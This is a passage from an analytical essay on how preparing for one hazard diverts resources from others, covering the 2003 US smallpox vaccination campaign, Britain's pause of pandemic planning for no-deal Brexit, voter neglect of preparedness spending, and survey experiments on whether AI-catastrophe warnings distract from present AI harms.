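After 2001, fear of terrorism changed the work of local health departments as well as FEMA's. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer smallpox vaccine to health workers and emergency crews, in case terrorists or a hostile state released the virus. Nobody had caught smallpox naturally since 1977, and the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972. But the disease kills about 30% of the people who catch it, and officials feared that stocks of the virus existed outside the American and Russian laboratories authorised to keep it.

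Nobody could say how likely an attack was. Bush said the government had no information that one was imminent. John Modlin, who chaired the government's advisory committee on vaccines, said its members understood the risk to be "low but not zero" and could not put a number on it. His remark appears in *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, a review of the campaign by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises on health policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency in charge of the campaign, sponsored the review.

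### The plan and the turnout

The CDC planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, starting on 24 January 2003. In a smallpox attack, these workers would trace the outbreak, treat the first patients and vaccinate the public. Up to 10 million other health workers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews would be vaccinated next, followed by any members of the public who insisted on it. In June 2002 Modlin's committee had recommended vaccinating no more than 20,000 people. In October it raised the number to 500,000 by assuming about 100 workers at each of some 5,100 hospitals, a calculation Modlin acknowledged was rough.

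By 4 April, the tenth week, 31,297 people had received the vaccine, about 6% of the first target, according to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003). The total reached 38,004 by 25 July, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). The campaign vaccinated few people after that, and only five in August 2004.

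Officials were calling the threat low, and many hospitals and health workers thought the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits. The vaccine contains a live virus that can spread to patients, and Congress did not pass a compensation scheme for injuries until April. Reports of heart complications then emerged. *The Implementation of the Smallpox Vaccination Program* (Institute of Medicine, 2005) describes how weekly vaccinations fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 to fewer than 1,500, and to a few hundred by the end of April. The CDC's director said that as few as 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough, but did not explain where the number came from.

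### What local health departments reported

The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) represents the country's nearly 3,000 local health departments. In January 2003 it sent them a short web survey about how the campaign was affecting them, and 718 replied. Its executive director, Patrick Libbey, presented the results to a Senate subcommittee the following week, on 29 January. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Implementation of Smallpox Vaccination Plan* (2004) contains Libbey's testimony.

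Different NACCHO figures appeared in the spring. GAO took two of them from what it called a recent survey. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003), an article in the newsletter State Health Watch, gave the number of departments behind one of them. *Terror Fears Bring New Health Funding*, by the journalist Judith Scherr, added a figure for departments that had benefited.

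| What departments reported | January testimony | Figures published later |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox work hurt their other bioterrorism preparedness | 58% of 718 | 79% of 539 |
| Other public health services suffered | 35%, because of smallpox work | 53%, because of smallpox and other bioterrorism work |
| Other public health work benefited | 37%, from smallpox or other bioterrorism work | 37%, from the new funding |

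GAO and Scherr describe the 53% differently. According to GAO, these departments said that resources for services such as childhood immunisation had gone to smallpox and other bioterrorism work. According to Scherr, they said that preparing for bioterrorism had made routine services difficult to maintain. GAO's version is the weaker claim, because a department could divert some resources and still maintain its services.

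The 58% and 79% figures probably come from the same survey. Seventy-nine per cent of 539 departments is about 425, which is 59% of 718, so NACCHO may have left out the departments that skipped the question when it calculated the higher figure. The research brief that State Health Watch quotes also describes disruption "before a single volunteer was vaccinated", which suggests that the answers were collected in January. The Institute of Medicine, however, dates the 79% to a survey in March. Unless two separate questionnaires turn up, the difference between the figures is poor evidence that the problem grew worse.

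All these figures were reported by parties with a stake in the results. Only about a quarter of local departments replied, and those under the most strain had the most reason to reply. NACCHO was asking Congress for money at the time. Libbey told the senators about the 37% who had benefited, but NACCHO left that figure out of the press release that Infection Control Today published. The survey also didn't measure effects on health, such as how many children caught measles or how many patients' tuberculosis went untreated.

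Even so, more departments reported harm to their other bioterrorism work than to everyday services. They worried particularly about preparation for attacks with anthrax, ricin or nuclear materials. Preparing for one rare disaster had taken effort away from preparing for others. At the same hearing, Senator Tom Harkin asked whether the campaign would divert money to one threat instead of building a system for several, and Libbey said yes, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Lawmakers Voice Doubts on Smallpox Vaccination Plan* (2003).

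### Why the new money did not protect existing services

Health departments had more money than before, because in January 2002 the government had announced $918m for states and large cities to prepare for bioterrorism in general. But that November the CDC told health departments to pay for the smallpox campaign out of the same money, and by March 2003 they had, on average, committed all but 7% of it.

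The CDC put the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 a person. The associations of state and local health officials, which also counted planning, training, screening and follow-up, estimated averages of $265 and $204. At those rates, vaccinating 500,000 people would have cost between $102m and $133m, while 7% of $918m is about $64m. Congress voted another $100m in April, more than the estimated gap. One local official later told a House committee that the money came too late, because her department had already cut other work.

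Funding also did not quickly provide more nurses. Libbey had told the Institute of Medicine's committee in December 2002 that some departments had used their federal grants to hire specialists in epidemiology, communications and information technology, who could not readily run vaccination clinics. The people who could were already working in childhood immunisation, maternal health and other clinics. States had less than three weeks to write their plans and less than two months to get ready, which left little time to recruit and train anyone else.

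Crowding out can happen this way even while budgets grow. If the number of qualified staff is fixed in the short run, a new task takes hours away from existing work. Extra money helps only once it has trained more people or paid existing staff to work longer.

In a rehearsal in Arlington County, Virginia, a clinic following the CDC's guidelines needed 80 staff to handle 90 to 100 people an hour for eight hours, or roughly 50 minutes of staff time per person. At that rate, vaccinating 500,000 people in a month would have occupied about 2,300 to 2,500 full-time workers, fewer than one for each local health department, so the clinics alone were a modest burden on average. Much of the disruption must have come from planning, training and public information, which a department had to provide however few people volunteered. That would explain why services suffered before the first vaccination,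 and why the Institute of Medicine found the work "all-consuming" for many small departments.

### The services that departments postponed

Health departments in 182 jurisdictions, about a quarter of those that answered the January survey, delayed or cancelled clinics for services such as childhood and influenza immunisation. Libbey said staff who normally worked on communicable diseases had moved entirely to smallpox, so control of tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases was falling behind. Other departments cancelled family planning clinics and cut tobacco control and maternal and child health services. California Healthline's *New York Times Examines Impact of Smallpox Vaccination Plan on Public Health* (2003) also lists children's dental examinations and tuberculosis screening among the affected services.

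A cancelled clinic is better evidence of crowding out than a shrinking budget share, because the health department had planned to hold the clinic. But NACCHO's total combines clinics that opened a few weeks late with clinics that never opened, and the harm to patients could be very different in the two cases.

The amount diverted from other health programmes varied between places. Onondaga County in New York spent $485,635 more than the $458,000 it received for bioterrorism preparedness. Its health commissioner, Lloyd Novick, told Scherr that the county had "to shortchange other public health programs", including cancer programmes and home visits to women with high-risk pregnancies. In McLean County, Illinois, the director estimated that terrorism work took about 40 hours of staff time a month, or about a quarter of a full-time job, away from work on tuberculosis and sexually transmitted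 diseases.

Health departments were also under other pressures. Most state governments were in severe budget crises, and some officials may have blamed smallpox for cuts that would have come anyway. The respiratory disease SARS strained many departments later in the spring, but it had not reached North America when NACCHO ran its January survey. The CDC accepted that the campaign was displacing other work. Its deputy director for public health programmes, Ed Thompson, called the delays "the price of preparedness". This admission is stronger evidence than another complaint from a health department, because the CDC had every reason to play the problem down.

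### Benefits to other work, and the monkeypox outbreak

Some departments gained from the preparations. Libbey attributed the 37% to new working relationships with hospitals, doctors and emergency services, which also helped with other public health work. In Contra Costa County, California, better communications helped officials inform parents quickly about a case of tuberculosis at a high school. Poki Namkung, who ran the health department in nearby Berkeley, said her department had cut nothing and that she now spent about 80% of her time rebuilding public health services with the federal money. But Berkeley's volunteer health commissioners worried that staff were spending less time on the city's poor minority communities.

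Researchers outside the health departments also found benefits. *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (Staiti, Katz and Hoadley, 2003) drew on visits to 12 communities chosen to represent the country, and found that preparedness had given public health more visibility, stronger infrastructure and better coordination. It also found that staff had been diverted and some programmes delayed, but described these effects as modest. The study covered bioterrorism preparedness as a whole, so it could have found a net benefit even if the smallpox campaign did more harm than good.

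The first practical test came in May and June 2003, when monkeypox, a disease that resembles smallpox, broke out in Wisconsin and spread to five other states. Health Secretary Tommy Thompson said that state planning for bioterrorism was proving useful, because "this level of preparation can also assist in unexpected natural outbreaks". The Institute of Medicine's committee agreed that familiarity with smallpox seemed to have helped. But 13 days passed before anyone alerted the CDC to the outbreak. Monkeypox was also an unusually favourable test, since few natural diseases resemble smallpox so closely. Training doctors to recognise a smallpox rash would do much less to control influenza or tuberculosis.

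### The Institute of Medicine's judgement

In August 2003 the committee wrote that the emphasis on vaccination had "perhaps" detracted from wider preparedness, but it credited the campaign with vastly better communication between health departments, doctors, police and emergency services. Its final report dropped the "perhaps" and concluded that the focus on a single disease, and the resources this required, had burdened the public health system "to the detriment of other public health activities", both routine services and preparation for other emergencies. It also found that the campaign's planners appeared not to have analysed these effects sufficiently in advance.

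The judgement deserves some weight because the CDC had sponsored the committee, which supported preparing for smallpox. But the committee had few scientific studies and relied on NACCHO's figures, officials' testimony and newspaper reports. The judgement therefore adds less to the survey evidence than its firm wording suggests. It is well established that departments diverted staff, but nobody measured how much illness resulted or how much of the lost work the departments later made up.

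The committee also thought that a hospital could prepare well for smallpox without vaccinating anyone in advance. Virginia Commonwealth University Health System had done so out of concern for its patients' safety. It adapted its buildings for smallpox patients, trained staff in diagnosis and infection control, and planned to vaccinate them rapidly if an attack came. Vaccination within three days of exposure prevents the disease or makes it milder in most people, so staff could still be protected after an attack. Training in infection control is useful against many diseases, whereas vaccinating staff in advance, the focus of the CDC's campaign, protects only against smallpox and its close relatives.

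## British pandemic planning before COVID-19 and the no-deal Brexit plans

The smallpox campaign took staff from everyday health services to prepare for an attack that never came. The opposite happened in Britain in 2019, when officials stopped work on pandemics to prepare for a scheduled political event. Britain was due to leave the European Union on 29 March 2019. If the two sides had agreed no terms by then, the government expected severe disruption to food and medicine supplies, transport and borders. Operation Yellowhammer was its contingency plan for this "no-deal" exit. The deadline was postponed three times before Britain left with a deal on 31 January 2020, just as COVID-19 was arriving.

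The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal power to compel evidence, opened its hearings in June 2023. LBC's *No-deal Brexit planning may have 'crowded out' work on the UK's resilience* quotes the opening statement of the inquiry's lead lawyer, Hugo Keith, who said that no-deal planning had "crowded out and prevented some or perhaps a majority of the improvements" that central government knew it had to make. When the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett (2024), published her findings in *Module 1 report*, she treated the diversion of staff as one of several causes of inaction, along with bureaucracy, poor institutional memory and too little outside scrutiny.

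### The programme after Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency bodies and prisons spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. In the scenario, the disease affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The report on the exercise listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that British plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. In March 2017 the government created the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons. Its tasks included drafting an emergency law, preparing hospitals and care homes for a surge of patients, and planning for large numbers of deaths.

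The programme had problems before it lost staff to Yellowhammer. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who directed the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". Officials had planned to finish the work by early 2018, but that April ministers set out another year of it. The ministerial committee that had asked for the board did not meet after February 2017.

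### What Operation Yellowhammer stopped

The board met in November 2018 and then did not meet again for a year, although it had committed to meeting every six to eight weeks. The Cabinet Office memo *Delivery of NSC (THRC) Programmes* (January 2019) recommended pausing the "significant majority" of the pandemic influenza work until Yellowhammer ended. The BBC journalist Jim Reed reported in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* that health department officials slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 pieces of work on pandemics.

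Keith read out a list of this work when he questioned Matt Hancock, the former health secretary, at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Officials had marked each item "continue" or "stop". According to a table of the Cygnus lessons published by the inquiry, they also paused their priority for the coming year, a plan setting out which organisation would do what in a pandemic.

| Work | Decision | State when COVID-19 arrived |
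|---|---|---|
| Draft pandemic law | Continued | Drafted; became the Coronavirus Act |
| Planning for excess deaths | Continued | Partly finished |
| Update of the 2011 influenza strategy | Stopped | Not done |
| Surge plans for healthcare | Stopped | Largely complete, but not yet developed with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| Surge plans for adult social care | Stopped | Some guidance issued in 2018; unfinished |
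| Plan for running the national response | Paused | Unfinished |

Emma Reed, the health department director who jointly led the board, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she had assigned her staff to finish the draft law and other important work instead of organising meetings. Less work therefore stopped than the year without a meeting suggests. The lack of meetings did weaken oversight, though. Nobody gave ministers the progress report due in March 2019, and Hancock did not recall knowing that the board had stopped meeting.

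A March 2019 memo published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows that three people, filling the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts, were left to handle policy on pandemic influenza and other dangerous infections. The official who wrote the memo was new to the subject. In a team that small, a whole line of work can end when one experienced person leaves.

The pause also spread to the devolved governments. In Northern Ireland, the staff who had been updating the surge guidance worked on Yellowhammer instead throughout 2019, and they had not resumed the update when COVID-19 emerged. Scotland's board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Welsh officials apparently thought they should wait for the UK board to update the 2011 strategy, which was among the work London had stopped.

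### Whether officials would otherwise have finished the work

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons were still incomplete. Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not". That is right, but the effect of Brexit planning should be judged by how much work was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived in January 2020. A programme that was running late in 2018 could have finished much more by then if it had kept its staff.

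The evidence of crowding out is stronger here than in the American disaster budgets, because officials stopped specific work they had planned and gave the reason in writing. But the programme had been short of staff from the beginning, so it isn't clear how much of the work was left unfinished because of Yellowhammer.

Hancock argued that finishing the work would have made little difference, because Cygnus dealt with coping with a pandemic, not stopping one. He had an interest in saying this, since he had signed off the transfer of staff. But Hallett made a similar criticism, that the exercise gave participants no chance to practise suppressing the virus.

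His argument is most convincing for the influenza strategy, since an update might well have kept the old assumption that nobody could stop a pandemic. It is weaker for care homes, which badly needed plans for coping with one. Local councils were legally responsible for these plans, but Hancock said that when the pandemic struck, his department could find only two, both wholly inadequate.

Emma Reed defended the decision by contrasting a "real and present and credible threat" with "the risk of a threat". She feared that a no-deal exit would leave care homes short of workers, medicines and money. Keith responded by citing the government's own assumption about deaths in a severe influenza pandemic, which Reed recalled as around 800,000.

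Expected loss helps to compare the two positions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a pandemic was 2% a year, which gives an expected loss of 16,000 deaths a year. Delaying preparations by a year adds only the deaths that the delayed work would have prevented. That is 160 expected deaths if the work would have cut deaths by 1%, and 1,600 if it would have cut them by 10%. A short pause to avoid a serious and likely shortage of medicines could be reasonable if the delay added 160 expected deaths, but a bad mistake if it added 1,600.

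Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had led the government to rearrange its priorities. Repeated interruptions like these leave long-term work permanently behind, even if each one is easy to justify.

### The staff and supplies that Brexit planning added

Michael Gove, who ran no-deal planning as a cabinet minister from July 2019, and his colleague Oliver Dowden told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had improved Britain's ability to respond. Dowden said it had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19 because the government could redeploy the roughly 15,000 extra staff it had recruited. Gove agreed and added that the planning had forced departments to work more closely together.

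Hancock gave the more specific example of a health department team that had prepared for blocked ports by finding out which suppliers held which medicines and where. He said that hospitals came within hours of running out of intensive care drugs at the peak of the pandemic, and that he thought they avoided it only because of this work. He is again defending his own decision, but the work would plausibly have helped, since information about medicine stocks is useful in any shortage. Hallett also heard evidence that no-deal planning had increased stocks of critical medicines and improved the government's knowledge of supply chains.

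The gains might have been possible without the losses. The 15,000 were new recruits, whereas the pandemic programme lost people who already knew the subject. Keeping a handful of these specialists at work would have cost little compared with recruiting 15,000 people. They were harder to replace than general staff, just as American health departments could not quickly replace the nurses they moved to smallpox work.

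Hancock thought it impossible to know whether the benefits outweighed the harm, and Hallett did not try to calculate whether they did. She acknowledged the benefits but concluded that the system was under constant strain and "reliant on stopping work on preparing for one potential emergency to concentrate on another".

### Planning for a single scenario

Hallett also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was for influenza. Dunton (2023) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that Chris Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, acknowledged the shortcomings of the "ready for flu, ready for anything" philosophy.

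The narrowing came from the way the government assessed risks. For each kind of hazard, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and departments prepared for it. The influenza scenario assumed hundreds of thousands of deaths, while the one for other new infectious diseases assumed few deaths and little spread beyond hospitals. Neither covered a disease other than influenza that infected the whole population, as COVID-19 did. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* gives the COVID-19 toll as more than 235,000 deaths by the end of 2023, which is within the range imagined for influenza in Cygnus.

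Preparations for other diseases were correspondingly small. England had four specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections, each routinely providing two beds. Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious diseases, expected to test a few hundred people in an outbreak.

In February 2016 officials rehearsed their response to an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. The exercise, named Alice, produced 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing and a paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak. Nobody was assigned to carry them out. When COVID-19 arrived, South Korea and Taiwan could expand testing quickly, whereas Britain had to build large-scale testing and contact tracing from scratch.

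Hancock thought planning for the wrong disease was a smaller mistake than the doctrine of dealing with the consequences of a pandemic instead of stopping it. He thought this doctrine would have failed against influenza too. The 2011 strategy stated that the government did not plan to close borders, stop mass gatherings or control public transport "during any pandemic".

He also pointed out that planning for influenza had some advantages. Protective equipment bought for influenza worked against COVID-19, although the antiviral drugs did not. Influenza plans assumed that people without symptoms could spread the disease. A plan modelled on the coronaviruses known before 2020 would have assumed that they couldn't, and would have been wrong about COVID-19.

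Much of the influenza work was also useful against COVID-19, including the draft law and an advisory group on ethics. The useful parts mostly dealt with the consequences of a pandemic. Similarly, American terrorism grants helped with the aftermath of hurricanes but also paid for some prevention work that was useless against them. If planners had seriously tried to stop the influenza virus, their plan would have included mass testing and quarantine, which would have made it more useful against other diseases.

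In February 2017 the ministerial committee agreed that planning should cover pandemics with different characteristics, and that officials should consider more radical ways to control transmission. The readiness board's work plan left out both. Lack of money does not fully explain why planners considered so few possibilities, since writing more scenarios costs little compared with building laboratories. The influenza scenario therefore seems to have diverted more attention than money from other pandemics. Hallett recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

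### Why rare disasters lose the contest for money

Hallett accepted that paying for enough laboratories and contact tracers in advance would have been a significant investment, but she thought it plainly worthwhile given the cost of creating a system during the emergency. However, a government that had made the investment in 2015 would have had no results to show voters at the next election.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how American voters respond to such spending. They combined results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in almost all US counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief,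 nearly 16 times the $195m it spent on preparedness.

For each county and election, Healy and Malhotra estimated

vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁·damage + β₂·relief + β₃·preparedness + β₄·previous vote share + error,

where vote share is the percentage won by the president's party. Damage and spending cover the three years before the election, and each enters as the logarithm of one plus the amount per person. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings. Including the previous vote share matters because counties that had supported the president's party received more relief.

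The estimate for relief was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person would therefore add 0.454 × ln(11/2), or about 0.77 percentage points, to the vote for the president's party. That is about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so there was no sign that voters rewarded it.

Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within a single presidential term, which counts against the explanation that the benefits arrive after a president has left office. The kind of payment mattered more than the timing. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris. Most preparedness spending is also collective. A public laboratory has the same political disadvantage because it gives voters no direct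 payment.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth. In counties where preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the current cycle was about 0.105% lower. Average damage was $47bn a cycle, so that reduction was worth $49.4m. Increasing preparedness spending by 1% over two cycles cost $6.7m, so each extra dollar saved $7.37.

The works last beyond one cycle but wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. With interest at 4% a year and depreciation at 6%, the saving in each four-year cycle is worth about 68% of the saving in the one before. Adding up the savings over all future cycles gives about $15 for each dollar spent.

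The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the saving in a single cycle. The returns are also averages, so the next project a government funds may be less useful than those it chose first. The data mainly concern floods, storms and fires, which come often enough to measure, so the $15 figure can't be applied to pandemics.

The same accounts show that, excluding grants to fire departments, American spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, the last presidential election before Hurricane Katrina. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to the new priority on terrorism. Spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 if the fire department grants are included, but most of those grants were related to terrorism.

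Voters' indifference to preparedness helps to explain why pandemic planning was short of staff in 2017, but not why Yellowhammer took priority over it in 2019. No-deal planning was also preparedness, for an event that did not happen. But a no-deal exit had a known date and a cause for which voters could blame the government. Ministers who had done nothing would have faced the consequences within months, whereas neglect of pandemic planning might not show for decades.

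Better information might change the incentive. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that found people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages over relief, not because they lack experience of disasters. Hallett recommended that each government report to its legislature at least every three years on the costs and benefits of reducing major risks compared with accepting them. All four governments responded to her recommendations in January 2025 and sent updates in January 2026, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

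## Survey experiments on warnings of AI catastrophe

Politicians have a reason to act on a hazard when voters worry about it, so the distraction argument would be stronger if reading about AI catastrophe made people less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. Two political scientists from the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

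### The headlines and the questions

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

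The first experiment, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and ideology, which does not make them representative in other ways.

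In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

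### Whether concern about present harms changed

The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi give a P value for each effect, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the effects and the unadjusted P values. Where the P value rounds to zero, the table gives the widest interval consistent with it.

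| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
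| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

The catastrophe headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point. In the third experiment, participants still thought that present harms were more likely than catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing present harms.

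Respondents rated the impact of the two harms about equally, which is odd if one of them could end humanity. A ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top for people to express the difference.

Concern about present harms may have risen slightly. The capability rating went up in the first experiment, but the evidence for an increase was weaker in the third. Even the first result is hard to interpret as concern, because none of these questions measured how worried people were. Someone who has just read that AI might destroy humanity may think it more powerful, and so more capable of anything.

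In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi do not count this as reliable evidence that such warnings distract people from present harms, because the adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05 and the drop did not recur in the third experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi had good reason to adjust for multiple testing. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would pass the threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. But they want to show that an effect is absent, and the stricter threshold that reduces false positives also makes it easier to miss a real effect.

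The simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.05. This average deserves little weight because the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The difference may be due to the experiments' designs. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated only one statement about present harms, while those in the third rated all of them. The experiments suggest that a large immediate drop in concern is unlikely, but warnings may slightly reduce how serious people think present harms would be.

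### Effects that the experiments could not measure

Participants read five headlines once, so the experiments cannot show whether any effect would last a week or what months of such headlines would do. The control group had also lived through the extinction warnings of 2023, so the comparison measures the effect of a few more warnings, not of the whole campaign.

Participants could call every harm serious, but a minister with a fixed budget has to choose which ones to work on. British officials stopped pandemic work in 2019 even though they still believed that pandemics were dangerous. Officials and funders may also respond differently from the public, because they hear from lobbyists and experts and have to justify their choices to others.

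Conversely, stories about present harms could make people less concerned about catastrophe. The experiments included a group that could help test this, but in the article Hoes and Gilardi discuss only the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

Some readers concluded more than the evidence supports. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the 2023 objections to the extinction warnings, has also changed his mind about whether such warnings distract from present harms.

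### The finite pool of worry

The idea that one fear displaces another long predates the dispute about AI. The Association for Psychological Science credits the phrase "finite pool of worry" to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) applied the idea to climate change. She argued that worry moves people to protect themselves more than statistics do, and that global warming was too remote to frighten most people. But she warned that campaigners who made it more frightening might reduce concern about other dangers.

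Her main evidence came from an experiment in which Argentine farmers made the same crop decisions under two scenarios, the second of which added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. With the forecast, their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5.

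This is suggestive, but the farmers rated four worries side by side, which may have led them to compare the worries instead of judging each separately. Weber's other example was the period after the September 2001 attacks, when concern about terrorism rose and Americans seemed to become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties. Many other things also changed in those months.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because it was a far bigger shock than a seasonal forecast. Evensen and colleagues found that people in Britain thought climate change about as serious in June 2020 as they had a year earlier. On four of five questions about whether climate change was real and caused by humans, people had moved very slightly towards accepting that it was.

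Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Earlier research had found that concern about it fell during the recession that began in 2008, when climate change was less familiar. People who had heard about the climate strikes, Australian wildfires or melting glaciers did not change their views any more than those who had not. If opinions on climate change have hardened, the result is a poor guide to AI, on which most people formed their opinions more recently. The headline experiments are then more valuable, because they tested views on AI itself.

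Sisco, Weber and colleagues studied the United States, Italy and China. An early version of their study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, that person's worry about climate change tended to rise as well, which is the opposite of what a fixed pool of worry would produce. The researchers summed this up as "worry begets worry". Perceived similarity between the two threats explained only part of the link. The correlation does not prove that one fear caused the other, because a person going through an anxious month might report more worry about everything.

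Research on social media gives the older hypothesis more support. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change contained less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after adjustment for climate news, natural disasters and political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. If COVID-19 did displace fear about the climate, the effect faded as people got used to the pandemic.

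### Why attention can fall when worry does not

Attention takes time, so someone who spends an evening reading about a virus cannot also spend it reading about the climate. Newspapers likewise have limited space on the front page. Worry, at least as surveys measure it, is closer to an opinion. A person can hold many opinions at once without thinking about any of them, and can report them when asked.

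This difference makes surveys less reassuring than they look, because asking about a danger also reminds people of it. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes research in which the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. A survey question may have the same effect, so someone who has not thought about biased hiring software for months may call it a serious problem when a researcher mentions it, yet never raise it with a politician.

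Hoes and Gilardi's participants were also reminded of present harms, because they had to think about those harms to rate them. If catastrophe warnings work by keeping present harms out of people's minds, an experiment that reminds people of those harms will tend to miss the effect. Detecting it would require an open question, such as which problems with AI come to mind, or a count of what people read and discuss afterwards.

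However, a new danger does not always reduce attention to every other issue. In the study by Sisco and colleagues, tweets and news about climate change and terrorism declined as attention to COVID-19 grew, but those about the economy and unemployment increased, presumably because the pandemic was hurting the economy. A new danger can draw people towards problems they associate with it. AI catastrophe and present AI harms involve the same technology and often the same companies, so news about one might bring the other to mind. If so, warnings of AI catastrophe would be less likely to displace attention to present harms than the pandemic was to displace attention to climate change.

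### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between harms, which Hoes and Gilardi did not do. Its purpose was to compare messages for a campaign, not to test for distraction. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

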